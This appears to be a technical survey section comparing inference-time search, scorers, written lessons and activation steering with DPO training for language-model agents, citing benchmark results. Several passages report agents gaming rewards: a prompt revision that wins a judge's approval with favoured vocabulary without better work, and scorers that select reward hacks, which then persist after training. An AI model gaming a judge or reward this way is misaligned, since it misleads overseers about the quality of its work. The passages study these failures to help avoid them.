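Search with a good step scorer usually beat further training by a wide margin. An exception was the small model on TextCraft, where the widest search only matched a single run of the model trained on its own successes. The results depended heavily on the scorer. With the outcome scorer, widening the search lowered the small model's success on WebShop from 19.5% to 8.0%. Xi and colleagues suggest that false positives or reward hacking cause such declines. Another likely cause is that this scorer was trained on finished runs but used to score unfinished ones.

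Beam search has to return to earlier states, which many environments don't allow. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses one-step lookahead instead. The agent proposes several actions, a value model scores them, and the system executes only the best. The researchers tested this on real software issues with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on its own successful runs. On a sample of 50 issues, lookahead raised the success rate from 16.2% to 26.8%. Choosing the best of ten complete runs raised it to 31.3%, and the two methods together raised it to 41.7%.

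### DPO's log-ratio as a scorer

A model trained with DPO can also score runs, so no separate reward model is necessary. To score a run, a developer passes it through the trained model and the reference model and adds up the log-ratios of the agent's actions. For the best model, $\beta$ times an action's log-ratio equals how much the action improves the agent's prospects, as derived in the section on whole trajectories. *From r to Q* (2024) developed this interpretation of DPO.

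This log-ratio scorer tends to be weak. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing the best of five runs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on nine agent tasks. A single run scored 52.7 on average. A log-ratio scorer raised this to 54.7 and a value model trained on tree search results raised it to 61.5, while an untrained judge of the same size lowered it to 52.1. The log-ratio scorer in this comparison learned from the scores of individual runs instead of preference pairs, so a scorer from DPO might behave somewhat differently.

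Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation. They compared log-ratio scorers with reward models built with the same language model, data and loss, and found that log-ratio scorers rely more on superficial features of the wording. A log-ratio is calculated from the probabilities of particular words, so two equally good actions that are worded differently can get quite different scores.

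How developers add up the log-ratios also matters. When DPO follows SFT, the average log-ratio tends to fall below zero. If a typical action has a log-ratio of −0.1, a 20-step run scores one point lower than a 10-step run just because it is longer. For judging single steps, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compared a running total with the log-ratio of the current step alone. On a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, the DPO scorer got 23.2 with the running total and 27.8 with the current step alone.

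### Agent Q: search, DPO and both

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, measured search and DPO separately and together. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. At each web page $h$, the model proposes several actions, and the search follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h')}}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of the runs that took this action, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to the current page, $N(h')$ is the number of visits to the page the action leads to, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited a page ten times. It took action A seven times with an average result of 0.5, and action B three times with an average of 0.4. At $c=1$, A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.16, so the search tries B next. When the search reaches a new page, the agent finishes the run, and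 the result (1 or 0) updates the average of every action taken along the way. Since new actions have no results yet, the model also ranks the actions it proposes by how useful they look.

The same search supplies the training pairs. The method computes each action's value by averaging its results with its ranking, then pairs two actions from the same page if their values differ by more than a threshold. DPO trains on these pairs.

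Putta and colleagues ran tests on WebShop, using a model that had already trained on it, and on the live restaurant site OpenTable, using Llama-3-70B. On OpenTable, they applied DPO and search to the model after it had trained on its own successes. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| SFT on the agent's own successes | 31.3 | 67.2 |
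| DPO on whole trajectories | 40.6 | 71.8 |
| DPO on pairs from search (Agent Q) | 41.5 | 81.7 |
| Search without DPO | 48.4 | 84.3 |
| Search with Agent Q | 50.5 | 95.4 |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 37.5 instead of 40.6 for whole-trajectory DPO on WebShop.)

Search improved results more than DPO did on both sites. On WebShop, DPO added only about 2 points once the agent could search, so the two mostly fixed the same failures. The DPO agent nearly always bought something from the first page of results, and search made it look further. On OpenTable, the failure rate was 32.8% before either method, 18.3% with DPO, 15.7% with search and 4.6% with both. If the two had removed failures independently, the combined rate would have been 8.8%. The actual rate was probably lower because a trained model proposes better actions for the search to explore.

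OpenTable bookings take about 14 steps, twice as many as WebShop purchases, which may be why the finer-grained pairs helped more on OpenTable. The model's own rankings also helped, as DPO on search pairs reached only 75.2% without them.

The results with search may overstate how well the agent would perform in real use. GPT-4V judged whether OpenTable bookings succeeded, so some of the gain could come from bookings it wrongly marked as successful. The search algorithm also uses the result of each finished run to choose what to try next. If it did this during testing, it used information that an agent serving a customer would not have.

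Newer work also finds larger gains at inference time. With Llama-3-8B on WebShop, Xia and colleagues list 61.4 for SFT and 65.7 for ETO. Using their value model to choose the best of five runs of the SFT model gave 71.0, and a beam search gave 75.3, though it sampled up to 25 actions at every step. In Tang's customer-service project, guidance during the run added twice as much reward as DPO.

### Written lessons and steering

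An agent can also use past runs without choosing among candidates. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), the agent writes a short account of why its attempt failed, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Later systems save lessons for other tasks, either as general advice or as step-by-step workflows from similar tasks.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, compared such lessons with a method that uses no text. As a language model processes each token, it builds up a vector of numbers, its activation. Their method, NPM, collects activations from successful and failed runs at similar tasks and finds the main direction $v$ that separates them. While the agent works on a new task, NPM adds a multiple of that direction to the activation $h$ at one layer:

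$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

If the agent has never succeeded at a task, NPM contrasts the useful steps of a failed run with its repeated or invalid ones. In one household task that required heating an object, steering with whole runs shortened the agent's run from 33 steps to 14. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
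| No help | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
| General advice | 46.3 | 45.2 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 31.8 |
| Workflows | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| One fixed direction for all tasks | 47.0 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| NPM | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| NPM and workflows | 66.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 41.9 |

Specific lessons helped much more than general ones, and both kinds of text hurt performance on BabyAI. Steering did slightly worse than workflows on average but improved results when combined with them, perhaps because it keeps acting late in a run, when an agent may have drifted from its instructions. Using a single steering direction for every task greatly reduced performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld. NPM also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models, and it applies the same steering at every stage of a task.

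Lessons can also contain reward hacks. Wahi describes an automatic prompt revision that raised a judge's approval of an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

### How the two kinds of signal compare

The true outcome is usually available only in training. A benchmark stores the correct final state of the booking database, but no such record exists for a new customer's request, so an inference-time method must rely on a scorer's estimate. Software is a partial exception, because an agent can run existing tests on its own patch. However, a scorer can use information from the current task, including today's policy and the customer's answers, while a trained preference comes entirely from earlier tasks.

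Actions that can't be undone are a problem for search. An agent that tried eight ways of booking a flight could end up with eight tickets. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes during search may be hard to reverse in emails, payments and official filings. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that tree search is impossible if the environment can't return to an earlier state, but that an agent can still make several complete attempts in fresh copies of the environment and carry lessons from one to the next. An agent dealing with a live customer has no fresh copies, but one-step lookahead, lessons, steering and a trained preference still work because they all take effect before the agent acts.

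DPO also uses its extra compute before deployment, while selection uses it on every task. Suppose that DPO needs 4,000 runs to make its pairs, and that training takes as much compute as another 1,000. Best-of-8 takes seven extra runs per task, so DPO uses less compute overall after about 700 tasks. Stopping at the first run that the check accepts gives the same 77% success rate with an average of 2.8 runs, which raises that threshold to about 2,700 tasks. Training therefore suits an agent in constant use, while selection is better for rare or valuable tasks.

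Inference-time signals are easier to correct than trained preferences. A developer can delete a bad lesson from the notes, and can replace a faulty scorer without changing the agent. Undoing a trained preference means going back to an older checkpoint or training again, with the risks described in the section on running the training. But inference-time signals have no effect if someone runs the model without its scorer or notes, whereas a trained preference remains because it is part of the weights.

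An overseer can also see more of what an inference-time signal does. A log can show every candidate, its score and the system's choice, and anyone can read a lesson before it takes effect. With DPO, the overseer can read the preference pairs but cannot see what the model generalised from them. Wahi adds that readable text can still have unpredictable effects, because one extra line in a prompt may change behaviour greatly. Steering directions are harder to read than text, but easier to isolate than a change spread through all the weights.

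Scorers seem to transfer to new tasks better than trained agents do. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning an agent on one task usually made it worse at others, while a scorer trained on one task usually helped on others. They then changed the wording of ALFWorld in five ways. AgentGym, an agent that had been trained on the original version, fell from 61.9% to between 5.9% and 49.2%. An untrained Llama-3-8B with their scorer started lower, at 54.5%, but never fell below 48.5%. The same scorer, built from the 8-billion-parameter model's runs, improved a 70-billion-parameter model by 12.6 points. On one set of planning puzzles, however, choosing the best of five runs with the scorer did worse than a single run. The comparison involved fine-tuned agents in general, and DPO on a wide range of tasks might transfer better.

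### Training a model on its own best-of-n choices

A developer can select the best runs once and then train the agent to reproduce them. SFT on the best-of-n picks is the rejection sampling described in the first section. DPO can instead pair each pick with a rejected run, much as OffSeeker did. If this works, the agent can do in one attempt what used to take several. Selecting among its runs may then help less, because this kind of training made Xiong and colleagues' models more consistent without enabling them to solve many new problems.

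A large $n$ adds accepted answers to hard tasks, but many of them are wrong. With the check that accepts 10% of failures, 21% of accepted runs are wrong if the agent solves the task 30% of the time, 68% if it solves it 5% of the time, and 92% if it solves it 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the expected share of false passes keeps rising with the number of attempts needed to get a pass, and human experts who re-graded such answers confirmed the trend. Language-model judges underestimated the problem. Discarding tasks where only one run in many passes, or checking those runs a second time, would remove much of this error.

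A ranking scorer is also dangerous because it can select hacks, which made up 73% of the picks from 64 attempts in the earlier example. If the scorer is used only to select runs, replacing it solves the problem. But once the agent has trained on those picks, hacking is part of its ordinary behaviour and continues even if the scorer is replaced. It is therefore safer to use a smaller $n$ when collecting training data, and to test the trained agent with a check that wasn't used to choose the runs.
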